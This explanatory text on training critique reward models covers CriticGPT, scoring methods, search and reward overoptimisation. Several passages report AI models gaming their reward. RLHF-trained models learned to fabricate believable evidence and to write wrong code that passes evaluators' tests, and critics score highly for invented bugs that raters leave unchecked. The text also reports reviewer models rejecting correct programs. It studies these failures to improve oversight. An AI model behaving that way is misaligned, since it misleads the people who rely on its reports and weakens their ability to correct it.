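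But Wu and colleagues' comparison also includes a Bradley–Terry-style model of the same size and family that outputs only a number and averages 83.2. Its developers trained it on about 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples, so reasoning may partly make up for a lack of data. That could make reasoning attractive for critiques, where human comparisons are scarce. However, it can use hundreds of tokens per judgement, which adds up in reinforcement learning. Recent systems for checking automatic graders use this approach.

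### The reward model behind CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues used a method close to ChatGPT's to predict the contractors' overall rankings, so they probably used a pairwise loss like the one above. They do not give the formula.

The scoring model predicts the overall ranking rather than critique-bug inclusion, even though contractors agreed most about inclusion. Inclusion can be judged only when there is a reference bug, and training a critic on inclusion alone would have encouraged it to list every possible fault, real or not. The overall ranking discourages this, though raters disagree more about it.

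The reward model and the critic started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. ChatGPT also started from it, which helped the researchers measure how much the critique training contributed. A shared starting point is also useful because a reward model that understands less code than the critic may fail to detect bugs the critic invents. Malik and colleagues later found support for this choice in general chatbot training. They used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot, and results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family from the chatbot, even if it had scored well on their benchmark. However, two models with the same origin may miss the same errors.

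The training data mixed comparisons of critiques with ordinary comparisons of ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues chose the mixture that did best on held-out critique data, and used all of their critique comparisons and as much ChatGPT data as their resources allowed. Ordinary comparisons presumably teach much of what a critique reward model needs, such as recognising correct code and clear writing, but they were not enough by themselves. The researchers also trained a reward model and a critic on ChatGPT data alone, with a similar amount of training. Even without its later search step, CriticGPT caught more of the naturally occurring bugs than this critic and made fewer spurious claims.

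### What a single score hides

Suppose a critique earns w points for finding the serious bug and loses v points for making a false claim. B does both, so it beats the harmless complaint about the function's name whenever w is greater than v. A model trained on overall rankings learns some average of the raters' trade-offs but does not output w or v, so a developer who later decides that false claims deserve a larger penalty than the raters gave them cannot simply raise v. A low score also doesn't show whether the critic missed a bug or invented one.

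Separate scores would keep this information. CriticGPT's contractors had already answered the necessary questions, so a model could in principle have predicted bug inclusion and fake problems separately, though someone would then have had to choose how to weight them. Separate scores may not improve accuracy. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, regression on five attributes scored 92.4, slightly below the 93.0 for helpfulness alone. A better reason to use separate scores is that developers can see what they are rewarding and change it.

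### The ceiling on accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of critiques held out of training and count how often it scores the preferred critique higher. Even a perfect model would not reach 100%, because the raters disagree with each other.

Suppose each pair has one better-supported choice, and every rater independently makes that choice with probability p. Two raters agree when both make it or both miss it:

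p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

Saunders and colleagues found that raters comparing critiques agreed 75% of the time. If raters err independently and at the same rate, each makes the better-supported choice about 85% of the time, so a model that always made that choice would match a single rater's label only about 85% of the time. A model that matched 75% of the labels would do as well as another rater.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that raters always agree on half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. They still agree 75% of the time overall, but the best possible model matches only 75% of the labels. For raters who judge independently, the ceiling lies between this figure and the one for equally hard pairs. With 60% agreement, it would lie between 60% and 72%. A reward model with 70% accuracy on critiques could therefore be poor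 or almost as good as possible, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

The calculation also treats the majority's choice as the better-supported one. If most raters prefer a confident but false critique, a model that also scores it higher will match most of their labels. The ceiling limits how well a model can predict raters' choices, but it doesn't measure how often those choices are right.

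Using several raters per pair makes the test less noisy. Under the first set of assumptions, a perfect model would match the majority of three raters 94% of the time. Developers can also drop the pairs that raters disagree about. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did this and removed outlying labels, which raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance. Part of that gain comes from removing the hardest pairs, so high accuracy on the remaining pairs is weak evidence that a model can judge the hard ones.

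### What accuracy says about a reward

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model orders critiques like those in the test. That ability matters a great deal for choosing the best of several outputs. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

Accuracy was a much poorer predictor of results in reinforcement learning. Weak reward models gave poor results, but reward models related to the chatbot trained it about equally well with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for this kind of training but not sufficient.

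One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A model that scored A, B, C and D at 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would order all six pairs correctly, which is better than the model in the table. But it would barely distinguish a critique that finds the bug from a complaint about a name. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything written by the model it is training, that model learns slowly, even if the ordering is accurate. The same reward model can spread its scores widely for one critic and hardly at all for another, so its value depends partly on the critic it is training.

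The test pairs come from critics that existed when the raters made their judgements. Once training changes how the critic writes, the reward model has to score critiques unlike those it was tested on. Even if it predicts people's preferences correctly, it may reward critiques that don't lead to better answers. Yu, Xiang and colleagues found that raters preferred one method's critiques to those of two others, but answers revised with the preferred critiques were about as good as answers revised with the others.

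## Training and steering a critic with the scores

Developers can use a critique reward model's scores to train the critic, which changes its weights (the numbers in the network that determine what it writes). They can also leave the critic as it is, have it write several critiques of an answer, and keep the one with the highest score. Training takes a lot of computation, but only once. Selection needs no training, but every time it is used, the critic has to write extra critiques that are then discarded.

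Selection also can't find a critique that the critic never writes. Suppose a critic explains the shared list in `n_lists` in one critique out of ten. Eight attempts will include the explanation 57% of the time, and 28 attempts will include it 95% of the time. If the critic explains it only once in a hundred critiques, 28 attempts will include it about 25% of the time. Training can make such a critique common. CriticGPT used both training and selection.

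### Changing the critic's weights

The critic learns by reinforcement learning, which usually maximises this quantity:

expected score − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the critic in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the critic's writing has drifted from the copy's, and β sets the price of drifting. For a single critique c, the reward is

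R = r(q, a, c) − β × ln(π(c) / π₀(c))

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models with this reward in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which McAleese and colleagues cite for this step of CriticGPT's training.

Suppose the critique that correctly explains the shared list scores 1.2, β is 0.1, and the critic is 20 times as likely to write this critique as the starting model was. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, so the reward is about 0.9. As the critique becomes more likely, the penalty grows and the reward falls.

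The critic that maximises the objective has a simple form:

π(c) ∝ π₀(c) × e^(r(c)/β)

If one critique scores 0.8 higher than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(0.8/β). With β = 1, the factor is 2.2, the same as the odds that raters prefer it under the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 3,000, so the critic would almost always write the higher-scoring critique, even though nearly a third of raters would choose the other one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it change more to increase its reward.

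The penalty serves mainly to keep the critic's writing varied and similar to the texts that the reward model learned to judge. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The further it drifted from its starting point, the more reward it earned and the less natural its writing became, which is a mild case of overoptimisation. Runs with the same β could drift by quite different amounts, so in some experiments the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the drift near a target.

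CriticGPT's developers maximised the reward with PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. The critic writes a batch of critiques, and PPO raises the probability of a critique if its reward was higher than a second network had predicted, and lowers it if the reward was lower. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to move probabilities far from their values when the critic wrote the batch.

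Many newer systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead, which Lambert explains saves memory by doing without the second network. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For the four critiques of `n_lists` that the half-trained reward model scored 1.2, 0.4, 0.5 and −1.0, this gives 1.16, 0.16, 0.28 and −1.60. The first three critiques become more likely and the complaint about the function's name becomes less likely.

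GRPO suits critiques well because pairwise training doesn't make scores comparable between different answers. If the reward model adds 5 to the score of every critique of one answer, GRPO removes the 5 when it subtracts the average score of those critiques. But GRPO can't correct the order of the scores. It still favors the vague warning over the critique that explains the bug and adds a false claim, although the rater preferred the critique that explains the bug.

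*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses GRPO in this way. In one of its training conditions, a judge model scores each critique on six criteria, such as specificity and importance, and the average score is the critic's reward.

CriticGPT was trained only on requests for critiques, drawn from the same dataset used to train its reward model. That dataset included critiques by many versions of the critic, because contractors rated them over several months. Ratings of newer versions can greatly improve the trained model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, they collected new human comparisons during training and regularly retrained the reward model on them. In 71% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting model to one trained against a fixed reward model. For the simpler task of changing a text's style, new comparisons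 made no clear difference.

### Choosing the best of several critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic only on human examples, so they used the scores only to select critiques. They tested whether better critiques lead to better revisions. The model wrote a summary and then N critiques of it. The researchers kept the critique with the highest helpfulness score and had the model use it to revise the summary. For comparison, the model also revised summaries without a critique.

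Revising with a critique appeared to work better than revising without one, but only when the critique was chosen by its helpfulness score. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further, though the results were noisy. Small models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without a critique.

The advantage may disappear when both methods get the same amount of computation. The model could instead write eight new summaries and keep the one it judged least likely to contain a flaw. This took roughly as much computation as writing several critiques and keeping one, and worked about as well. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work better than either. So if the only goal is a better summary, writing critiques may not be the best use of the computation. But extra summaries don't help a rater who has to judge an existing one and needs to know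 what is wrong with it.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

McAleese and colleagues wanted longer critiques than CriticGPT wrote on its own, without the false claims that usually come with length. They used Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the critic keep writing. Generating more critiques and keeping the best would not have helped much if most of them were short.

It relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, which quote a piece of the answer and then comment on it. Each quotation is called a highlight. The search works like this:

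1. Add the marker that opens a quotation to the end of the critique, so that the critic has to quote some of the answer and comment on it.
2. Draw four continuations and score them with the reward model.
3. Keep the two that score highest. Remove the signal that ends each critique, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation.
4. Go back to step 1 with both critiques, and stop after four rounds.

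The first round produces four critiques. Each of the other three produces eight, because both surviving critiques get four continuations. That makes 28 in total, and all of them compete in the final choice, including those that the search dropped along the way. The winner is the critique with the highest value of

score + bonus × number of highlights

For illustration, suppose the search has produced these three critiques of a longer program:

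| Critique | Highlights | Score | Total with a bonus of 0.1 | Total with a bonus of 0.3 | Total with a bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | **2.3** | 3.5 |
| Long | 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | **3.6** |

The search picks the short critique when the bonus is below 0.2, the medium one when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the long one when it is above 0.5. With a bonus of 0.3, the search picks the medium critique even though the reward model predicts that only 40% of raters would prefer it to the short one.

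Overriding the reward model like this can make sense because its scores reflect how the contractors weighed missed bugs against nitpicks, false claims and wordiness, and a developer may care more about missed bugs than they did. The bonus lets the developer give more weight to finding bugs without retraining anything. But it is crude, because a highlight gets the same bonus whether the fault is serious, trivial or imaginary, and only the reward model's score can count against bad highlights.

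McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. Unless they say otherwise, their results for CriticGPT use the third bonus, averaging four highlights.

### How well CriticGPT did

To compare CriticGPT with people, McAleese and colleagues had contractors from the same pool write critiques. These contractors could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Other contractors, who were shown a description of the known bug, then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

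Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. According to McAleese and colleagues, the human critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. But the contractors also preferred ordinary ChatGPT's critiques to the human ones on these bugs, so CriticGPT's training doesn't fully explain their preference.

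The margin was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier contractor had caught:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | Preferred CriticGPT | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a human critic | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as these, but both leads are clearly real. CriticGPT leads the human critics by 91 Elo points and leads ChatGPT by 90. If the Elo model fits these comparisons, ChatGPT and the human critics were about equally good on natural bugs, and CriticGPT's whole lead over people came from its training and search. OpenAI attributes part of the lead over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems.

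These bugs may have favoured the human critics, since a person had already caught each one. They are still a better indication of how CriticGPT would perform in ordinary use, because most of its training data contained inserted bugs and its skill at finding those may not transfer fully to other kinds.

McAleese and colleagues also estimated that a model without critique training would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match the trained critic through size alone. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers trained critics of many sizes, with pre-training computation ranging from a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's to the full amount. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and so did models with critique training. The researchers made their estimate by extending the trend for ChatGPT.

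The estimate of 30 favours critique training, but it is rough. The researchers call the extrapolation naive, and it extends well beyond the largest model they tested. It also covers only inserted bugs and a critic without the search step. That critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, so the same calculation for those bugs might not favour it.

### Catching more bugs or making fewer false claims

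Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a false claim. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision and recall. A critic has high precision if most of its claims are true, and high recall if it finds most of the bugs.

Some of the trade-off comes simply from the number of remarks. Suppose each remark has a 25% chance of identifying the serious bug and a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two remarks catches the bug 44% of the time and contains a false claim 28% of the time. With five remarks, the figures are 76% and 56%. The critic is just as accurate per remark, but it looks less reliable because contractors judge whether a critique contains at least one fake problem, which is more likely in a longer critique.

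A critic trained on the scores also learns when to keep quiet. Suppose a remark raises the score by 0.3 if the fault is real and lowers it by 0.5 if it isn't, and the critic believes it is real with probability p. Making the remark pays off on average if

0.3p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0

which means p has to be above 62.5%. A critic with a hunch that is right half the time should leave it out, even if the bug would be serious. In a search with a bonus of 0.3 per highlight, the threshold falls to 25%. With a bonus above 0.5, even a remark that is certainly false would be worth including, so developers can't raise the bonus indefinitely.

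This fits the results for CriticGPT, which without the search made fewer spurious claims than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which had made the critic more conservative, and to the critic having received less training computation than ChatGPT.

The second reason probably matters a lot, since even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than the critic with a similar amount of training on ChatGPT data alone. Training on critiques therefore doesn't have to reduce recall. The comparison can't show how much caution reduced recall, because both models had gone through reinforcement learning.

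Adding the search made CriticGPT more comprehensive, and varying the bonus produced critics ranging from brief and reliable to thorough and error-prone. People working with CriticGPT balanced thoroughness and reliability better than CriticGPT did alone at any of these settings.

The researchers then ran the same search with ChatGPT as the critic, using the critique reward model to choose. ChatGPT's critiques also became more comprehensive, but never very precise, probably because the search can only choose from what the critic writes. If 30% of a critic's remarks are spurious, only 12% of its six-remark critiques will be free of them, compared with 53% if 10% are spurious. The search can discard bad continuations as it goes, but when all four contain a bad remark, it still has to keep two.

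Length may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT's critiques averaged four to seven highlights across the four bonus settings, while CriticGPT's averaged two to five, so the comparison is weak evidence of how precise ChatGPT would have been with shorter critiques.

### Where to set the balance

McAleese and colleagues set the balance after training, but developers can also build it into the reward. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find faults in machine learning papers. The reward came from other models' judgements of the critiques instead of human preferences. It combined precision, the share of the critic's points that were correct and important, with recall, the share of known important faults that it found:

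F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 10%, F1 is 18%, while their ordinary average is 50%.

When the researchers removed part of the reward, the critic became much worse at whatever that part had measured. The full reward gave a precision of 47.4% and a recall of 51.4%. Rewarding only precision raised it to 65.0% but lowered recall to 10.3%. Removing the check on whether the critic's points were correct lowered precision to 13.1% and hardly changed recall, at 53.0%.

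Scoring the whole critique at once also worked better than having the critic write one point at a time and rewarding each separately, with an average F1 of 45.1% against 37.1%. A likely advantage is that a score for the whole critique can account for overlap between points.

Without such training, current models tend to report too much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 73.8% of the known faults in the same test, but only 29.3% of its points were correct and important. Recall depended heavily on the grader, falling to 54.2% when Ryu and colleagues used a different model to grade the critiques, while precision changed little, to 27.3%.

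A small gain in precision can come with a large loss of recall. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a model that classifies programs as correct or incorrect. On hard problems, penalizing it for accepting incorrect programs raised precision from 77.8% to 81.0% but lowered recall from 76.7% to 62.9%. A slightly larger share of the programs it accepted were correct, but it rejected many more correct ones. This model gives verdicts instead of critiques, so the tradeoff could be quite different for a critic.

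The best balance depends on who will use the critiques. Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for deployment. They favour precision in their own code reviewer because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They set the balance with written instructions, which can ask for only the most certain and serious bugs or for as many findings as possible. For automatic checks used to train a code-writing model, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept more false alarms, and they warn against using one checker for both jobs.

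CriticGPT's intended use falls between these two, since people read its critiques but their judgements become training data. Raters can reward bad code when CriticGPT misses a bug and penalise good code when it makes a false claim. To find the best setting, McAleese and colleagues would have had to collect a separate set of human judgements for each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results. They considered that too expensive and left the question open.

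## How optimising the score can make critiques worse

A reward model rates some critiques higher than people would and others lower. These errors may roughly cancel out across a large test set, but a critic in training writes more of whatever scores well, including critiques that the reward model overrates. The longer training continues, the more of the score can come from overrating. This is overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the critiques stop improving or get worse.

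Random error alone would only make training less effective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, texts that score s have an average quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the quality, critiques that score 2 have an average quality of only 1. They are still better, on average, than critiques that score 1, so raising the score does no harm.

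Optimising the score makes critiques worse when the critic starts writing critiques unlike those the raters saw. Suppose critiques with four remarks were usually better than critiques with two in the training data. The reward model may then score a critique with twelve remarks even higher, although most of the extra remarks are padding. Gao and colleagues give a similar example about long answers, and think such errors explain most of the decline in their experiments.

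### The scaling laws of 2022

Measuring overoptimisation takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. Then they optimised against the small models and tracked what the large one thought of the results. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point, and found that two formulas fitted well:

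true gain from best-of-N = d(α − βd)

true gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. This β is unrelated to the penalty for drifting in the last section. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

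For best-of-N, the KL divergence can be calculated exactly. Line up everything the critic might write from lowest to highest score, and let x be a critique's position between 0 and 1. A single random critique is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, while the best of N lands at x with density N·x^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 28, the number of critiques CriticGPT's search produces, this is 3.33 − 0.96 = 2.37, so d is 1.54. (The formula assumes 28 independent critiques, so it is only a rough guide to that search.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-N formula gives:

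| Critiques drawn | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 28 | 2.37 | 1.54 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The best number of critiques to draw here is about 43. Drawing 60,000 would lose most of the benefit, even though the winning critique would score higher.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimise more, although the researchers tried only two sizes. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so d can't be used to compare the two methods.

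### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a policy that may move by at most K (measured as KL divergence), the achievable gain grows roughly as

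√min(log M, K)

In a simplified model, comparisons give information only about the texts that raters compared, and M comparisons cover at most 2M texts. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m texts is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. How far the policy moves, measured by K, also limits the improvement, to √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies.

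Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the rule on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. If the rule carried over to critiques, doubling the roughly 78,000 pairs in the CriticGPT data would raise the limit by only about 3%, a small gain for months of contractors' work. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

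A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test can still train a worse writer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some reward models to reason before choosing the better of two short stories, and others to choose immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But when the researchers used both kinds to train story-writing models, the immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 Elo points across all eight. The writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

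A more accurate judge could even train a worse writer. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than the version with 82.3%.

It would be premature to conclude that reasoning makes reward models worse, because the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently. The final measure of quality was another model from the same family that answered immediately, so it may have the same preferences as the judges that won. When a different model compared the best stories, it preferred those from the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better writer began with the same line. It still seems safe to conclude that the earlier warning about relying on test accuracy also applies to reward models that reason.

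### Wrong predictions and wrong preferences

In all of these experiments, the large model's verdict counts as the truth, so they measure only one fault, that the reward model mispredicts the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels may also differ from what people actually want. With critiques, this happens when people prefer the worse critique.

Suppose a rater compares two critiques of a correct program. One makes an honest remark about a variable's name. The other reports a security hole that doesn't exist. A rater who checks the claim rejects the false report, but one who doesn't check prefers it, because a security hole matters much more than a name. If raters leave a fraction u of such claims unchecked, the false report wins a fraction u of the comparisons, so it wins most of them when u exceeds one half.

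At u = 0.6, a perfect Bradley–Terry model scores the invention ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of 0.1 then multiplies the odds in favour of the invention by about 58. The reward model is already accurate here, so a larger one trained on more labels would only estimate the 60% more precisely.

A reference bug partly solves this problem. If one critique reports the known bug and the other invents a different one, the rater knows without checking that the first critique is right and that the second missed something serious. But suppose both critiques of `n_lists` explain the known bug, the shared list, and one adds that the function crashes when n is zero. The function may have other bugs, so the rater still has to check the extra claim. A rater who doesn't may count it in the critique's favour. Raters also have to check the claims when both critiques miss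 the known bug.

So a reference bug does more to stop critics from missing faults than from inventing them. Consistent with this, McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was still quite high.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether RLHF exploits human weaknesses. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely changed.

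People also became easier to fool. The table shows how often they accepted an output that was wrong:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models fabricated more believable evidence, and their wrong programs often passed every test that the evaluators thought to write.

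In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll report a serious problem with the experiment behind these numbers. Its code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the stories. The answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could only learn to sound convincing. When Fluri and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

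They reran only the story task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. The new reward model also accounts for part of the change. When they used it with the stories cut off again, the critic learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. For the programs, the code cut off about a third of the prompts, so the cutting could matter less there.

The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the same critique. They argue that many developers have to shorten their inputs, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to read them. That may be a fair imitation of some supervision, but it is a poor one of ordinary RLHF, and the size of the effect probably depends heavily on withholding the stories. The study is still a warning for training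 critics, because a rater judging an obscure claim about an unfamiliar library is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story.

### The biases that matter most for critiques

Researchers have measured most of the relevant biases on ordinary answers rather than critiques, so the numbers below show which biases to look for in a critique reward model, but not how strong they will be.

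**Length.** Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared models' preferences with the majority of three people. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Newer reward models can have the opposite problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favoured the right answer much more often when that answer was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias towards wordy answers, were more likely to prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. A critique reward model with that flaw would give a critic a lower score for explaining a complicated bug properly.

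**Number of complaints.** CriticGPT's trade-off between catching bugs and making false claims has a parallel in peer review. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, attributes one system's high recall of critical flaws to the number of flaws it lists. Many of those flaws were valid, so a long list isn't necessarily padding. But a reward model could learn to score critiques by the number of remarks they contain, whether or not those remarks are valid.

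**Overstated severity.** There is less evidence for this problem. *TADDLE* looks for exaggerated minor flaws, among other defects, in reviews written by language models, but that doesn't show how often reward models score exaggeration too highly. It is still a concern because exaggerated flaws are harder to catch by checking than invented ones. If a critique calls a slow loop a critical failure, a rater who checks will find the slow loop and then have to judge how much it matters. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed on that kind of judgement.

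**Confident tone.** When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at preferring those answers to wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. A critic that is 60% sure of a serious bug is most useful if it reports the bug and says how sure it is, but such a reward model would score it higher for sounding certain.

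In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time for jargon, and also for vagueness. This is partly because of the training data, in which people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. The models seem to have turned slight tendencies like this into strong ones. Across all five features tested, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the error is in the reward models rather than in the judgments of the people tested.

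**Finding fault with sound answers.** In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen reported that language models reject far more correct programs when they have to explain their verdict and propose a fix. That would be bad for critics, whose job is to explain faults, but Sabry repeated the study in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) and found a much smaller problem. With the original scoring, Sabry's reviewers rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 60.7% in the original results. Sabry also found that the released code for checking one benchmark never ran that benchmark's tests. After people settled the disputed labels, the reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also explained it and proposed a fix. When they rightly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed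 the tests.

Critics can also find too few faults. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to criticise its own solutions. After learning from examples alone, the model marked 4% of its answers wrong when 27% were. After reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate critiques, it marked 21% wrong when 29% were. How readily a critic finds fault therefore depends a lot on what its developers reward. Training on tampered code could make critics find fault too readily, because every answer contains a bug and a rater never has reason to prefer a critique that finds nothing wrong.

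### Remedies and what they cost

The drift penalty is the most common defence, but the evidence for it is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the penalised policy had a higher predicted reward but no higher true quality. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths of a similar penalty, and the weakest produced the best writer, which peaked at 1,122 Elo points, compared with 357 for the strongest. A penalty takes little computation, but a strong one prevents real improvement as well as false improvement. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, the amount of drift allowed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

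An ensemble scores each critique with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. Suppose four models give a critique with an invented bug scores of 3.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 1.05 and the lowest is 0.2, so one model's mistake no longer decides the reward. This requires training and running four models instead of one. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles as a way to reduce overoptimisation, but Fein and colleagues note that ensembles can't single out and remove a particular bias. In their results, the five reward models erred in different directions on length, so an average might cancel some of that error, but all five penalised hedging, so their average would too. Models trained on the same raters' labels will also share the raters' mistakes.

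Researchers can also correct a single bias directly. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on long and short correct answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. With 64 answers to choose from, this cut the average correlation between length and reward on mathematics problems from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method needs few labels and no retraining, but it lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

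Such a small gain suggests that length was only a small part of the problem. Similarly, in the 2024 work on direct methods, a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse. Length corrections need particular care with critiques, because a critique that reports one more real bug is longer for a good reason.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores changed little. That is a useful improvement for the effort of generating the pairs, but the models still disagreed with the majority on almost a third of the cases designed to expose these biases.

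Developers can deal with the cause more directly by collecting fresh labels on the critic's latest output and retraining the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve if the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. The true gain rises by

β × d × log k

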